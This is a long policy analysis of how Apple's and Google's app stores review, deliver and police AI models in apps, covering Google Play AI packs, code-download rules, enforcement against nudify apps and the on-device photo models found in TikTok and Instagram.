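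The unreviewed route is faster for developers who want to update a model often. Apple-hosted packs save the cost of a server, which may be enough to persuade a small company with a 2.5 GB file to use them, but this is a weak incentive for developers who would prefer that Apple not inspect their models.

### Apps from outside the App Store

In the EU, developers can also offer iPhone and iPad apps through other marketplaces or on their own websites. In Japan, they can offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces. Apple's guidelines used to name the EU and Japan, but since June 2026 they have referred to "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

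These apps still go through Notarization, a narrower Apple review that applies only the guidelines Apple has marked for it. In the April text, those included the ban on downloaded code in 2.5.2, the ban on hidden features in 2.3.1(a), and the rule on physical harm.

Notarization applied only part of guideline 4.7 to chatbots. Developers remained responsible for the software, needed age limits and had to follow the rules on data and system functions. Notarization did not require them to filter content, take reports, provide the index or disclose the size of a download under 4.2.3(ii). A diary app from another marketplace could therefore offer a chat model with no filter or report button without breaking these rules, although the marketplace might have its own.

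Apps distributed outside the App Store also have fewer ways to deliver a model. Apple hosts asset packs only for apps in the App Store and in TestFlight, its service for testing unfinished apps. Other apps have to include the model in the bundle or download it from a server that Apple doesn't run, so they can't use the only delivery route on which Apple reviews a separate model file.

Under Guideline 2.3.1(a), Apple can still block an app from installing through these other channels if its developer markets it misleadingly. Since October, Rijo reports, the guidelines have also allowed Apple to do this when an app facilitates human trafficking or the exploitation of children. Apple might be able to use the rule on misleading marketing if the diary's developer advertised a private journal and then turned its chat model into something else, but Apple would have to learn about the new model from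 someone else.

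## Google Play: split packages, AI packs and models from other servers

Android developers can also deliver a model from the store's servers or their own. Google Play ties a model to its app more tightly than Apple does, because a developer can't replace an AI pack without releasing a new version of the app. But Google's size limits make the packs awkward for large chat models, and its rules appear to let an app download such a model from anywhere.

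### How Google Play builds an app

Developers upload an app to Google Play as an Android App Bundle, a single file that phones can't install directly. Google turns it into files that they can install:

1. The developer uploads the bundle, which contains the app's code, images, text and models, with instructions about which phones should get which parts.
2. Google builds a base APK from the parts that everyone needs and split APKs from the rest. A split might hold the text for one language, the code for one type of processor, or an optional feature.
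3. When someone installs the app, Google Play sends the base and the splits that suit that person's phone.
4. The app can request optional parts later.
5. When the developer releases an update, Google Play sends only what has changed.

Google lets developers define groups of devices by memory, chip, phone model or hardware features, and choose an AI model for each group. Two people with the same version of an app can therefore have different files.

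Suppose the diary's developer trains a large mood classifier for phones with at least 8 GB of memory and a small one for phones with 4 to 8 GB. Both go into the bundle, in folders whose names differ only by a suffix that identifies the group of phones. The build process removes the suffix, so the diary's code uses the same folder name on every phone and loads whichever model the phone received. If a phone fits several groups, it gets the model for whichever of them the developer listed first. A phone with 3 GB fits neither group, so it gets an empty pack unless the developer has supplied a default model.

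Such differences can affect how well an app works. Oliveira offers two models in Palabrita, his word-guessing game. Phones with at least 8 GB of memory can use Google's Gemma 4 E2B, and those with at least 2 GB can use Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen was worse at following instructions. In about 15 informal test sessions, its output began to deteriorate after about three generations in a row, while Gemma's stayed consistent for five to seven.

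Google has an advantage over outside researchers because it has the whole bundle, including every variant of every model. LLMAID could miss a model in a split package it hadn't collected. But a reviewer who opens the app on one phone tests only the variant meant for that phone. A dishonest developer could exploit this, because the targeting settings can include or exclude particular phone models.

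### What AI packs contain and when they arrive

AI packs are the part of the bundle that Google designed for models. Google doesn't charge for delivering them, and developers can choose when each pack arrives:

| Delivery time | When the model arrives | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install-time | With the app | The model is ready when the app first opens |
| Fast-follow | Automatically, soon after installation | The user may open the app before the model is ready |
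| On-demand | When the app requests it | People who never use the feature need not download the model |

The diary's developer might deliver the mood classifier at install time and the chat model on demand. If the user is not on Wi-Fi, Google Play delays any download over 200 MB until the user agrees to use mobile data or reconnects to Wi-Fi. As with the download notice that Apple requires, the user may not learn that the file is an AI model.

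An AI pack may contain only models. Developers must put code, including the libraries that run the model, in the base app or in a feature module, which is a package for an optional feature. A feature module can have the same delivery time and target devices as the AI pack, so the code and the model can arrive together. Google separates models from code in its own delivery system, a distinction that Apple's rule on downloaded code leaves unclear.

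Because a new model needs a new app version, Google receives the file and can review it with the code that will use it. This avoids a problem with Apple's asset packs, where a new model can reach an old version of the app that has a weaker filter. On Google Play, someone who hasn't updated the diary keeps both the old model and the old filter. But a faulty model also stays on the phone until the user gets the new version.

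Developers can also use Google's staged rollouts, which send an update to some users before others. If the diary's developer released the warmer chat model this way, two people with identical phones might have different models for a while. Their apps would have different version numbers, though, which wouldn't be the case if the model came from the developer's server.

A developer can withdraw a model by having the app delete the AI pack that contains it from the phone. However, *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* warns that Google Play may automatically download a fast-follow pack again after the app deletes it. The post therefore recommends on-demand packs, though to save storage space rather than to withdraw a dangerous model.

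### Fitting a language model into a pack

Google limits each AI pack to 1.5 GB and each version of an app built from the bundle to 4 GB, measured by compressed download size. In May 2026, *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* quoted upload errors with the same limits, written as 1,500 MB and 4,000 MB. Compression helps little because language models prepared for phones hardly shrink.

Gemma 4 E2B, the larger model in Palabrita, is a 2,583 MB file. Dividing by 1,500 gives 1.72, so the model needs two packs. The same calculation for all seven models that Oliveira considered gives these results:

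| Model | File size | Packs needed without compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 614 MB | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,005 MB | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1,600 MB | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 1,830 MB | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2,583 MB | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3,650 MB | 3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3,910 MB | 3 |

A developer can split a model file into pieces because the app can rejoin them. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* describes splitting Gemma 4 E2B into pieces of about 1,200 MB and putting them in separate on-demand packs. After downloading the packs, the app copies the pieces into one file and deletes the packs. The phone temporarily needs up to 4.8 GB of space, twice the size of the model.

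The size limits alone therefore don't force a developer to use another server for any of these models. Phi-4 Mini comes closest to the limit, leaving only 90 MB for the rest of the app. A single model of more than 4 GB wouldn't fit.

An app with several models can also exceed the 4 GB limit. Palabrita's two models total 3,197 MB, which is within the limit, but the two Gemma 4 models total 6,233 MB. A developer might try sending each phone only one of them, but it's unclear whether this would work. Google's guide suggests that it would, because it applies the limit to each version of the app built from the bundle, but the error message refers to the total size of the bundle's packs.

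Even when a model fits, a developer may find it easier to download it from another server:

- **Joining the pieces.** The developer has to write and test code for this, and the phone needs the extra space.
- **Requests in the background.** The app can request an AI pack only while it's open on the screen. When the blog's author tried to request one from a keyboard, the request failed, so a keyboard app would have to send its user to a settings screen first.
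- **Testing.** Google's tool for testing bundles on the developer's own computer crashed on files larger than about 2.1 GB.
- **Changing models.** Every new model needs a new app release. During development, Oliveira replaced Gemma 3 1B with Qwen3 0.6B in less than eight hours, and the software he used needed only a change of settings.

Cost is a strong argument for AI packs. If 100,000 people installed the diary app and each downloaded a 2,583 MB model, Google would deliver about 258 terabytes for free. But a developer might also avoid the cost by having the app download a model from a public model-sharing website such as Hugging Face. Google would then have no copy, and the developer might not control the file.

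Splitting a model also makes it harder to identify. Li and colleagues recognised renamed public models by comparing hashes, but neither half of a split model has the same hash as the original. Google has all the pieces and the code that joins them, so it could rebuild the file and check it, but a scanner that examined each pack separately would miss the match.

### Does the ban on downloaded code cover weights?

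Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy prohibits apps on Google Play from updating themselves except through Google Play, and from downloading "executable code (such as dex, JAR, .so files)" from elsewhere. A dex file contains compiled Android code, a JAR file is a package of Java code, and a .so file is a library compiled for the phone's processor. Google still used this wording in June 2026.

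A file of weights is none of these, and the ban doesn't mention models. Google also keeps code out of AI packs, so the most natural reading is that weights don't count as executable code and an app may download them from any server.

When Google refers to an app updating itself, it probably means changes to the app's program files, not the download of a new model. Otherwise, a game that downloaded a new level would also have updated itself. A stronger objection is that some model formats are close to being programs, but the policy makes an exception for code that runs in a virtual machine or an interpreter (software that reads a program and carries out its instructions, as a web browser does with JavaScript), where the code has indirect access to Android's functions. The software that runs a model works similarly, and the model itself usually has no access to the camera or contacts at all.

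Under the exception, any code in an interpreted language such as Python or JavaScript that an app loads after installation must not allow "potential violations of Google Play policies". This condition matters more for the scripts a model writes than for its weights. A chat model that wrote Python scripts for the diary app to run could put the developer in breach of the policy, even if downloading the model was allowed.

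Unlike Apple's guideline 2.5.2, Google's ban doesn't depend on whether the download changes the app's features. If weights aren't code, the diary's developer could replace the chat model with a slightly warmer one or one that recommends medication without breaking this rule. To object to the medical model, Google would have to rely on its rules about what the app does.

### Rules for what a model produces

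Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers content that generative models create from users' prompts. Its examples are chatbots that are a central feature of an app, and images or videos that AI generates from text, images or speech. The policy makes no exception for models that run on the phone or come from another server.

Developers have to prevent their apps from generating content that Google bans, such as material that facilitates child abuse. They also have to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. In its explanation of the policy, Google holds developers responsible for what their apps generate and gives other examples of violations, such as content that encourages self-harm, recordings of real people that help scammers, and fake official documents.

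The policy excludes apps that only host AI content, apps whose only feature is summarising other material, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts.

The diary's chat model probably falls under the policy, because a conversation about the user's day is a feature in its own right, not just a better way to write an entry. This weakens the argument the developer could make that the diary is a productivity app. The mood classifier only picks a label, so the policy's examples don't fit it.

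Palabrita is a less clear case. Its model generates text, but the game, not the player, writes the prompt. Oliveira let players chat with the model after each puzzle, but he removed the chat before the end of his five-day project. Even with the chat, he could have argued that guessing words was the central feature. The game would still have to follow Google's general rules on offensive content, but it might not need a report button for its hints.

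Users' reports go to the developer, not to Google. Without server logs, the developer needs the report to include the relevant messages. The app could ask permission to send them and, if the phone is offline, save the report for later. Google might learn about the problem only if the user also complained to Google Play.

### Testing after release

Aquino (2026), who is responsible for trust and safety on Google Play, wrote in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that Google tests apps repeatedly, not just when developers submit them, for protections against sexual images of people who haven't consented. Aquino said these efforts involved reviewing thousands of apps.

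Repeated testing could reveal a change that the developer never reported. If the diary's developer put a new model on the server, a tester's copy of the app could download it just as a customer's would. Google could then test the model even though its rules didn't require anyone to submit it. But the tester would have to run the app after the change, on a phone that received the same model as the affected users.

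The tests Aquino describes also cover only one kind of harm. An image editor might refuse every request to undress someone and still produce convincing fake identity documents.

Google asks developers to give reviewers access to every AI feature, including those that require payment or work only in certain countries. It also advises them to keep records of the harmful prompts they tried and how the app responded. These records could help a reviewer check a model that goes wrong only after many unusual prompts. But if the diary's developer replaces the model on the server, the old records are about a model that new users no longer get. In its post, Google doesn't tell developers to repeat the tests or notify it of the change.

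Some of the advice also suits cloud services better than on-device models. Aquino tells developers to add their own checks on a model's inputs and outputs rather than rely only on its built-in safety training. The diary app can do this on the phone. He also recommends learning from users' failed attempts to get the app to do something, but a developer who promises that conversations stay on the phone won't see those attempts unless users choose to share them.

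### Labels for AI-generated images

Google Play introduced AI labels in summer 2026. Android Authority's *Google Play Store is getting faster everywhere* (2026) explains that they warn users when a developer has used AI-generated media in a store listing, because the actual app may look different. The labels do not describe the technology inside the app.

A Play Store update dated 13 July added the labels for images in the EU, according to the release notes reproduced in 9to5Google's *What’s new in Android’s July 2026 Google System Updates [U]* (2026). Older images and those in some formats might not have a label yet, so a missing label doesn't show that a person made the picture.

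Phiture, an app marketing consultancy, says that since 2 August Google has required developers to declare AI-generated text, images and videos in their listings. If so, the labels depend at least partly on developers' honesty.

A torch app with an AI-generated icon could therefore have an AI label, while the diary app, with two AI models but ordinary screenshots, had none. Google already has a place to show such information and, if Phiture is right, a form for collecting it. Google could use a similar declaration to tell users that an app contains a generative model and where the model comes from.

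Developers use the Data safety form to describe how their apps handle data. In July 2026, Google told developers that its rules on user data, including disclosure and consent, also apply when they build another company's AI into an app. This could help a diary app user whose entries go to an AI company's server, but they wouldn't learn from it which model is on their phone.

### Apps from outside Google Play

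Android users can also install apps from other stores or from websites. These apps don't have to follow Google Play's content policies, and they can't use AI packs in the normal way. If an app that Google Play doesn't recognise requests a pack, Google first asks the user to confirm. If the user agrees, Google Play updates the app, which then has to request the pack again. A developer who distributes an app only outside Google Play therefore has to include the model in the app or have the app download it from another server.

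Google still checks such apps with Google Play Protect, Android's security scanner. It checks apps when people install them and scans the phone from time to time. If it finds a potentially harmful app, it can warn the user, disable the app or remove it. In June 2026, Google added more security checks for unverified apps.

Play Protect can disable an app that is already on people's phones, which stops the app from running its model, even offline. Removing the app from a store doesn't affect those installed copies. But Play Protect mainly looks for malicious software, such as apps that steal passwords, so it might not flag a diary app that gives dangerous medical advice.

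Google has also begun to require more information about who makes these apps. It set 30 September 2026 as the date from which apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand must have a verified developer to be installed on certified Android devices. Developers can register apps in Google's Play Console even if they distribute them elsewhere.

Registration could help Google find the person responsible for a harmful app. But it checks only the developer, while Apple's Notarization reviews the app itself. A verified developer can still put a new chat model on a private server without showing it to Google.

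## Apps that undress people in photos: a test of store enforcement

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photo look naked. The bans concern what an app does, so the stores can apply them without deciding whether a model counts as code. These apps therefore show how well the stores enforce a mostly clear rule.

### Searching the stores for banned apps

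For *Broken Promises* (January 2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, along with apps on a list from the news channel CNBC.

The researchers used only AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. If an app generated images or videos, they uploaded a photo of a clothed woman and prompted the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they tried to put the woman's face on a naked body. They used only free features. They also counted some apps they couldn't test, since those apps' home screens offered templates for undressing women.

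They found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. Since 38 were in both, that makes 64 different apps.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* (April 2026) examined the stores' search systems. Researchers used new accounts to search for seven terms, including "deepnude" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps they tested in each store could undress women or put them in minimal clothing.

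| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in the App Store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Apps found on Google Play | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Downloads since launch | 705 million | 483 million |
| Revenue since launch | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Apple removed | 27 or 28 | 15 |
| Apps Google removed | 31 | 7 |

The download and revenue figures come from AppMagic, an analytics firm. They cover everyone who installed these apps, including people who only wanted to put a friend's face on a film star, so they don't show how many people made nude images. The two lists also overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

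The search results are harder for the stores to explain. When a researcher typed "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", a search that led to several nudify apps. In three of the searches, the first result was an ad for a nudify app. Apple sells and places those ads itself. Google showed an ad for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes", which told users to upload a photo of a real person. A store employee could have found many of these apps by searching the store for the name of the banned function.

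Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 (70%) could make nude images of people without their consent, according to the news site Indicator. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others.

### Where the ban is less clear

Many of these apps have ordinary uses, and their developers may not have intended them to undress anyone. Google bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", but a face-swapping app may make no such claim. Both companies also have broader rules against sexual content that can cover such an app.

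The watchdog group also counted apps that put women in bikinis, because Google's policy mentions people who are "minimally clothed". Some developers dispute this. Kindroid, a companion chatbot, refused to send a topless picture of a character based on an uploaded photo but sent one of the character in a bikini. Its developer told the group that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for another app, Reface, said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it complied with all of Google Play's policies.

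The counts therefore include some apps that the stores might reasonably allow. But many of the examples are not borderline. One App Store app, Bodiva, made a test photo fully nude when a researcher tapped a template called "Show Off Body".

### What Apple and Google did

After CNBC and the watchdog group contacted Apple and Google in January, each company removed more than half of the apps on its list. Apple said it had removed 28, though the group counted 27, and Apple warned the developers of others. In April, Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was still investigating.

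Some apps stayed in the stores but changed what they would generate. In January, DreamFace turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her dancing topless. By the April report, it would show her only in a bikini. Collart, which had also produced nude videos, refused a similar request in March.

Another app, AI Dress Up, already had a filter that blurred a nude image and warned of adult content, but users could tap to see the image anyway. When the group asked the developer about this, he released a stricter Android version the same day and said the iPhone version needed more time.

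In these cases the companies acted after someone else had found the apps. Apple says it also rejects many nudify apps before they reach the store. That may well be true, but outsiders see only the apps that get through, so they can't calculate what share Apple catches.

Some developers also showed reviewers a different purpose from the one users later found. The research group AI Forensics linked 444 app records to one network, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). Of these apps, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 were in the App Store on 11 September 2026. Google had removed most of the network's apps before the magazine *WIRED* asked about them. Apple removed 19 after *WIRED* gave it the related web addresses.

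### San Francisco's demand

Because store policy had not stopped these apps, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general in May to take legal action against Apple and Google.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight in the App Store and five on Google Play. *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that he gave them 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. 9to5Mac's headline, *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, overstates this, because a cease-and-desist letter is a demand and only a court could order the removal.

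Apple told 9to5Mac that it had removed three of the eight apps and was closing their developers' accounts. It had also told the developers of four others to fix their apps or risk removal. Apple's statement didn't cover the eighth app. A Google spokesperson said the company acts against apps that people report for breaking its policies.

### Closing developers' accounts

Closing a developer's account goes further than removing an app, because the developer loses every app and can't upload the same one under a new name from that account. Apple closed about 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo, but that figure covers all kinds of violations.

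Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of App Review, argues that Apple now uses this penalty carelessly. In posts that Tsai quotes, he says that a separate fraud team used to close accounts for manipulative or misleading behaviour, and did so only in cases of real fraud. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen App Review close accounts itself, apparently without anyone else checking the decision. He describes a notice to an AI photo developer that didn't identify the app, the version or the date of the alleged offence.

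Shoemaker no longer works at Apple, so he may not know about every internal check. But his complaint describes a real problem with mixed-purpose apps. A developer who isn't shown an example of the offending image can't tell whether the filter failed, a template broke Apple's rules or Apple suspects deliberate deception.

### Apple's new wording for guideline 1.2

When Apple added guideline 2.5.19 on 16 October, it also revised guideline 1.2, its rule on content that users create. Guideline 1.2 now names "nonconsensual intimate imagery" as a problem, and it lists AI content creation apps among those it covers. Rijo reports that these apps need the same four safeguards as social networks:

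- a filter that stops objectionable material before anyone posts it
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- a way to block abusive users
- published contact information

As with guideline 2.5.19, Apple's announcement goes further than the rule. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" these images, but the rule lists them among several challenges and then sets out the general safeguards.

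A developer who ignores a violation after notice may breach Apple's code of conduct. Apple first asks the developer to remove the content and provide a plan for doing better, and it may take the app down until the developer shows improvement. If the behaviour is egregious or repeated, Apple can remove the app and expel the developer immediately. MacRumors reported that Apple had already introduced similar wording in June.

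This procedure suits an app like AI Dress Up, whose developer could fix a bad filter within a day. It makes less sense for an app whose main purpose is undressing people, where Apple would need to use its power to remove apps immediately.

The safeguards also fit social networks better than image generators. Someone who makes a nude picture of a classmate can send it through a messaging app without posting it in the app that made it. The filter would have to check what the model produces as well as what users share. Blocking abusive users and reporting posts do little for the classmate, who may not have the app or know which one made the picture.

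### What US law can require

The main federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The Act makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires certain platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

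The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and to those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. The Act doesn't mention app stores, and the more natural reading is that it doesn't cover them, because a store mainly distributes software. A lawyer could still argue that a store is a forum for developers' content, especially since the Act lists games as an example of user-generated content.

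Even if a court accepted that argument, the Act would probably not require a store to remove a nudify app, because a victim can ask for a picture to be removed, but the app is a tool for making pictures. Apple or Google might have to delete a screenshot of a real woman from a store listing but could leave the app on sale. The Act also doesn't make it a crime for an adult to create a fake nude of another adult and keep it on a phone, because nobody has published it.

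California's law goes further. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the state told Elon Musk's AI company to stop creating such images as well as sharing them, and to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. Chiu used the same idea against the stores. According to TechSpot, he argued in his letters that both companies help sell illegal deepfakes when they host the apps, handle the payments and keep a share.

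The payments matter because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. Apple and Google could argue that a nudify app is someone else's content, and Chiu can answer that taking a cut of each subscription is the stores' own conduct. The companies could reply that handling payments is part of running a store, and the courts would have to decide. Chiu's letters make it harder for either company to claim that it didn't know about the 13 apps.

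US lawmakers may also write a rule for the stores. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026) reports that in November they warned Apple and other technology companies to crack down on these apps or face action in Congress.

### Where the models ran

The watchdog group's reports don't show where most of the apps ran their models. The clearest evidence concerns Uncensored AI, an iPhone app that displayed a message saying that xAI might process the user's chats and images. When a researcher continued past the message, the app edited a photo of a woman to make her topless. The developer confirmed that the app used xAI's Grok model and said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content".

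The apps in the network that AI Forensics traced also depended on web pages where users uploaded photos, so their models almost certainly ran on servers. Collart told the watchdog group that it used an OpenAI service to check users' requests, which means at least the requests left the phone.

Other clues are weaker. Many apps sold credits or limited free users to a few videos a day, as a company might if it paid to generate each video on a server. But a developer can also charge for a model that runs on the phone. AI Dress Up's developer had to update the Android and iPhone versions separately, which suggests that at least part of its filter was inside the app but doesn't establish where the model ran.

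A tester could switch the phone to airplane mode and repeat the request. If the app still produced an image, the model would have to be on the phone. A failure would be less conclusive, because some apps need a connection just to check a subscription.

Good evidence shows that some nudify apps used servers, but the published findings of these investigations include no app that clearly ran its model locally. The stores struggled to police a banned function even in apps whose operators could have turned it off remotely.

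### If the model were on the phone

If a photo editor had contained a local image model that could undress people, the watchdog group could have found it in the same way, by uploading a test photo and looking at the result. Running the model locally would have made a difference only after the group found it.

The diary app's user is the person most at risk from a bad model, and so has a reason to want a better one. Someone who uses a nudify app wants the function that harms someone else. If the model ran on the phone and the developer released a safer version, this user could turn off automatic updates and keep the old version. The developer of Uncensored AI said he had tightened the moderation settings for image generation. When the model runs on a server, such a change can reach every user at once, including those who don't want it.

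A local model also removes a company that could intervene. xAI can refuse to serve an app that misuses Grok, and California can put pressure on xAI. If the developer built the app around a freely downloadable model instead, nobody would need to supply anything after the download. Each new image would also cost the developer nothing, so the app could be free. San Francisco's argument about payments would then hardly apply to that app.

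Investigators would lose evidence too. A server operator may have records of who uploaded a photo, when, and how many other people the same user targeted. With a local model, those records might exist only on the user's phone, and the police would need to identify the user before they could search the phone. A victim who had only the finished picture might never find out which app made it.

The one real benefit of a local model for victims is that it needn't send their photos anywhere. Any company that collects such photos could leak them, and Bodiva stores personal information in China, according to its privacy policy. The user can still share the result, though, so a local model protects victims only from the app's operator.

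The largest difference is in how the app can be shut down. Wherever the model runs, installed copies remain on phones after the store removes the app, but an app that relies on a server stops making images when the server closes, and a court can force it to close. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that one company, Briver LLC, had agreed to a permanent ban on running such sites and to pay $100,000.

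A court could also forbid the developer of a local app to distribute it, but installed copies would keep working without the developer's help. Google could try to disable them through its Play Protect scanner, but it would first have to treat the app as harmful even though the app did what its user wanted. The scanner would also have to reach the phone, which its owner would have good reason to keep offline.

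## Privacy labels and the photo models in TikTok and Instagram

People who use a nudify app know what it does to a photo, but apps can also run models their users have never heard of. *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024) showed that the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram analysed faces and photos on people's phones, in some cases before the user had recorded or posted anything. Both stores display privacy labels, in which developers state what data an app collects and why. Developers can leave these models out of the labels because neither store counts data that stays on the phone as collected.

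### Finding the models

A keyword search of the app's code would have missed TikTok's photo model. The model ran entirely inside compiled libraries and used a closed format, while earlier tools mostly looked for machine learning in an app's Java code. The researchers instead watched the apps as they ran:

1. They modified Android to log the functions an app called, along with the data going in and coming out.
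2. They searched the logs for signs of a model, such as machine-learning terms or numbers between 0 and 1, which are often probabilities.
3. They traced each image's path to the model, and the result's path to wherever the app put it.
4. They fed in thousands of test images and recorded the results.

This takes much more work than a keyword search, but it shows when a model runs and what it produces. The researchers also included the split packages that many earlier studies left out.

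The tests covered TikTok 32.1.5 and Instagram 309.1.0.41.113 on Pixel 4 phones. Either company may have changed its models since then, and the iPhone versions may use different models, as iPhone apps often do.

### TikTok's guesses about age and sex

TikTok's model analysed the live camera feed whenever the camera was open in the app, even if the user had not chosen a filter. It counted the faces, located them and estimated each person's age. It also gave each face a score called "boy_prob", which the researchers took to be the probability that the person was male. The app saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone.

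UW–Madison's announcement, *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone*, says the model runs when someone chooses a photo to upload, but the paper clearly states that it worked on the live camera feed.

To test the model, the team showed the phone 44,903 photos from FairFace, a public collection of faces with labels for age range, sex and seven racial or ethnic groups. The photos appeared on a screen in a dark room, and the experiment took two weeks.

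- **Age.** For children aged two and under, the median estimate was 13, so the model judged about half of them to be 13 or older. TikTok's minimum age for an account is also 13. The medians were too high for the younger age groups in general, but fell within the correct range at around 40.
- **Sex.** The model was unsure about young children and the oldest people. Among adults, it grew more confident about men with age, but not about women.
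- **Race and ethnicity.** Its guesses about sex were least certain for Black people and most certain for East and Southeast Asian people. It also estimated young people's ages more accurately if they were Asian. These differences in age estimates shrank among older people.

The paper reports medians and distributions, not the percentage of faces the model got wrong. It also groups faces by ethnicity, so it gives no error rate by skin colour. Photographing a screen may have made the model less accurate than it would be with real faces, but every group's photos went through the same set-up, so this is unlikely to explain the differences between groups.

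### Instagram's 512 scores

Instagram's model ran when someone chose a photo for a Reel (a short video post) or recorded one, before they posted it. It gave each image 512 scores between 0 and 1. Most were for things the image might show, such as "beard", "crucifix", "wheel_chair", "baby" or "nudity", and a few were for qualities such as blur. The app then selected the ten highest scores for further processing.

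West and colleagues tested ten of the facial features on AI-generated faces because existing photo collections lacked the right labels. They checked about 89% of the images by hand and used only those for the main comparison.

They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC, which is the percent chance that the model gives a picture of a person with glasses a higher "eyeglasses" score than a picture of a person without them. A perfect model would score 100, and random guessing would score 50.

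| Feature | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 81.9 (Indian women) | 96.4 (White men) |
| Eyeglasses | 78.0 (Asian women) | 94.2 (White men) |
| Long hair | 64.9 (White women) | 83.0 (Black women) |
| Jewellery | 55.6 (White women) | 70.5 (White men) |
| Braids | 15.2 (Indian women) | 84.3 (White men) |

The model did worse than guessing on braids in Indian women, usually giving the higher score to the picture without braids. This result could be based on few examples. In the university's announcement, one of the researchers says the model "seemed biased against one group", but the group with the worst results varied by feature.

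The team also looked for scores unrelated to what the picture showed. They replaced everything except the person with plain grey and compared the average scores for each group. Asian women had the highest average for "great_wall_of_china", and White men for "nudity". If Instagram used the nudity score to hide posts, it might hide some harmless pictures of White men, but the study doesn't show that Instagram did this.

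### What happened to the results

West and colleagues did not find out what either company used these results for. TikTok's chief executive had said the company would try to check whether the age users give matches the videos they post. That could involve a model like this one, but he was talking about posted videos, not everything the camera sees.

TikTok's privacy policy said it might infer a user's age and gender from the content they create or upload. It's debatable whether this covers someone who opens the camera and closes it without recording. In a follow-up study, the researchers wrote that they could not confidently connect either company's policy to its model.

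They found no evidence that the results left the phone. The university's announcement includes no response from either company.

A later column, *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, reports that a second examination of Instagram found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts, about three times as many as before. TikTok also contained code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, but this code never ran during the tests. Users would have had no way to notice if either company had switched on more of these functions.

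### What the stores mean by "collect"

Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* defines collecting data as "transmitting data off the device" in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for longer than they need to answer the request. Apple says data that an app processes only on the device "is not 'collected'" and doesn't have to appear on the label. If the developer derives something from that data and sends it off the device, Apple treats the result as separate data.

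Google defines collecting as "transmitting data from your app off a user's device". It also exempts data that the app processes only on the phone. Unlike Apple, Google requires developers to declare data that a server uses briefly and doesn't store, but it doesn't show this data in the Data safety section that users see.

Both definitions suit the problem privacy labels were meant to solve, which is that people can't see where an app sends their data. They don't cover what an app works out about someone without sending anything.

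### One photo in three designs

Suppose the diary app lets people add photos. A woman adds a picture of her son on a beach, and a model labels it "child" and "beach" so she can search for it later. The developer could build this feature in three ways.

If the app analyses the photo and saves the labels entirely on the phone, neither store requires the developer to declare anything, even if the model also estimates the boy's age and guesses his ethnicity.

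If the model runs on the phone and the app sends out its results, the photo stays on the phone, but words such as "child" and "beach" go to the developer's server, which keeps them. The developer has to declare the words but not the photo. Neither store has a category for facts that a model has inferred from a picture, so the developer might choose "Other Data Types" on Apple's label, which tells the user very little. A guess about ethnicity would fit the existing categories better, because Apple lists racial or ethnic data under "Sensitive Info" and Google has a category for race and ethnicity.

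The researchers had found something similar before. In 2022 they reported that Cisco's Webex extracted audio measurements from video calls while users had their microphones muted. Cisco stopped after they notified it.

When the model runs in the cloud, the app sends the photo to a server. If the server keeps the photo, the developer has to declare photos on both Apple's and Google's privacy labels. If the server analyses the photo, sends back the results and immediately deletes everything, Apple requires no declaration, while Google requires a declaration but doesn't show it to users.

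| Design | What leaves the phone | Apple's label shows | Google's label shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the phone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Results sent out and stored | "Child", "beach" | The results, under some data type | The results, under some data type |
| Cloud model, photo stored | The photo | Photos or videos | Photos |
| Cloud model, everything deleted at once | The photo | Nothing | Nothing |

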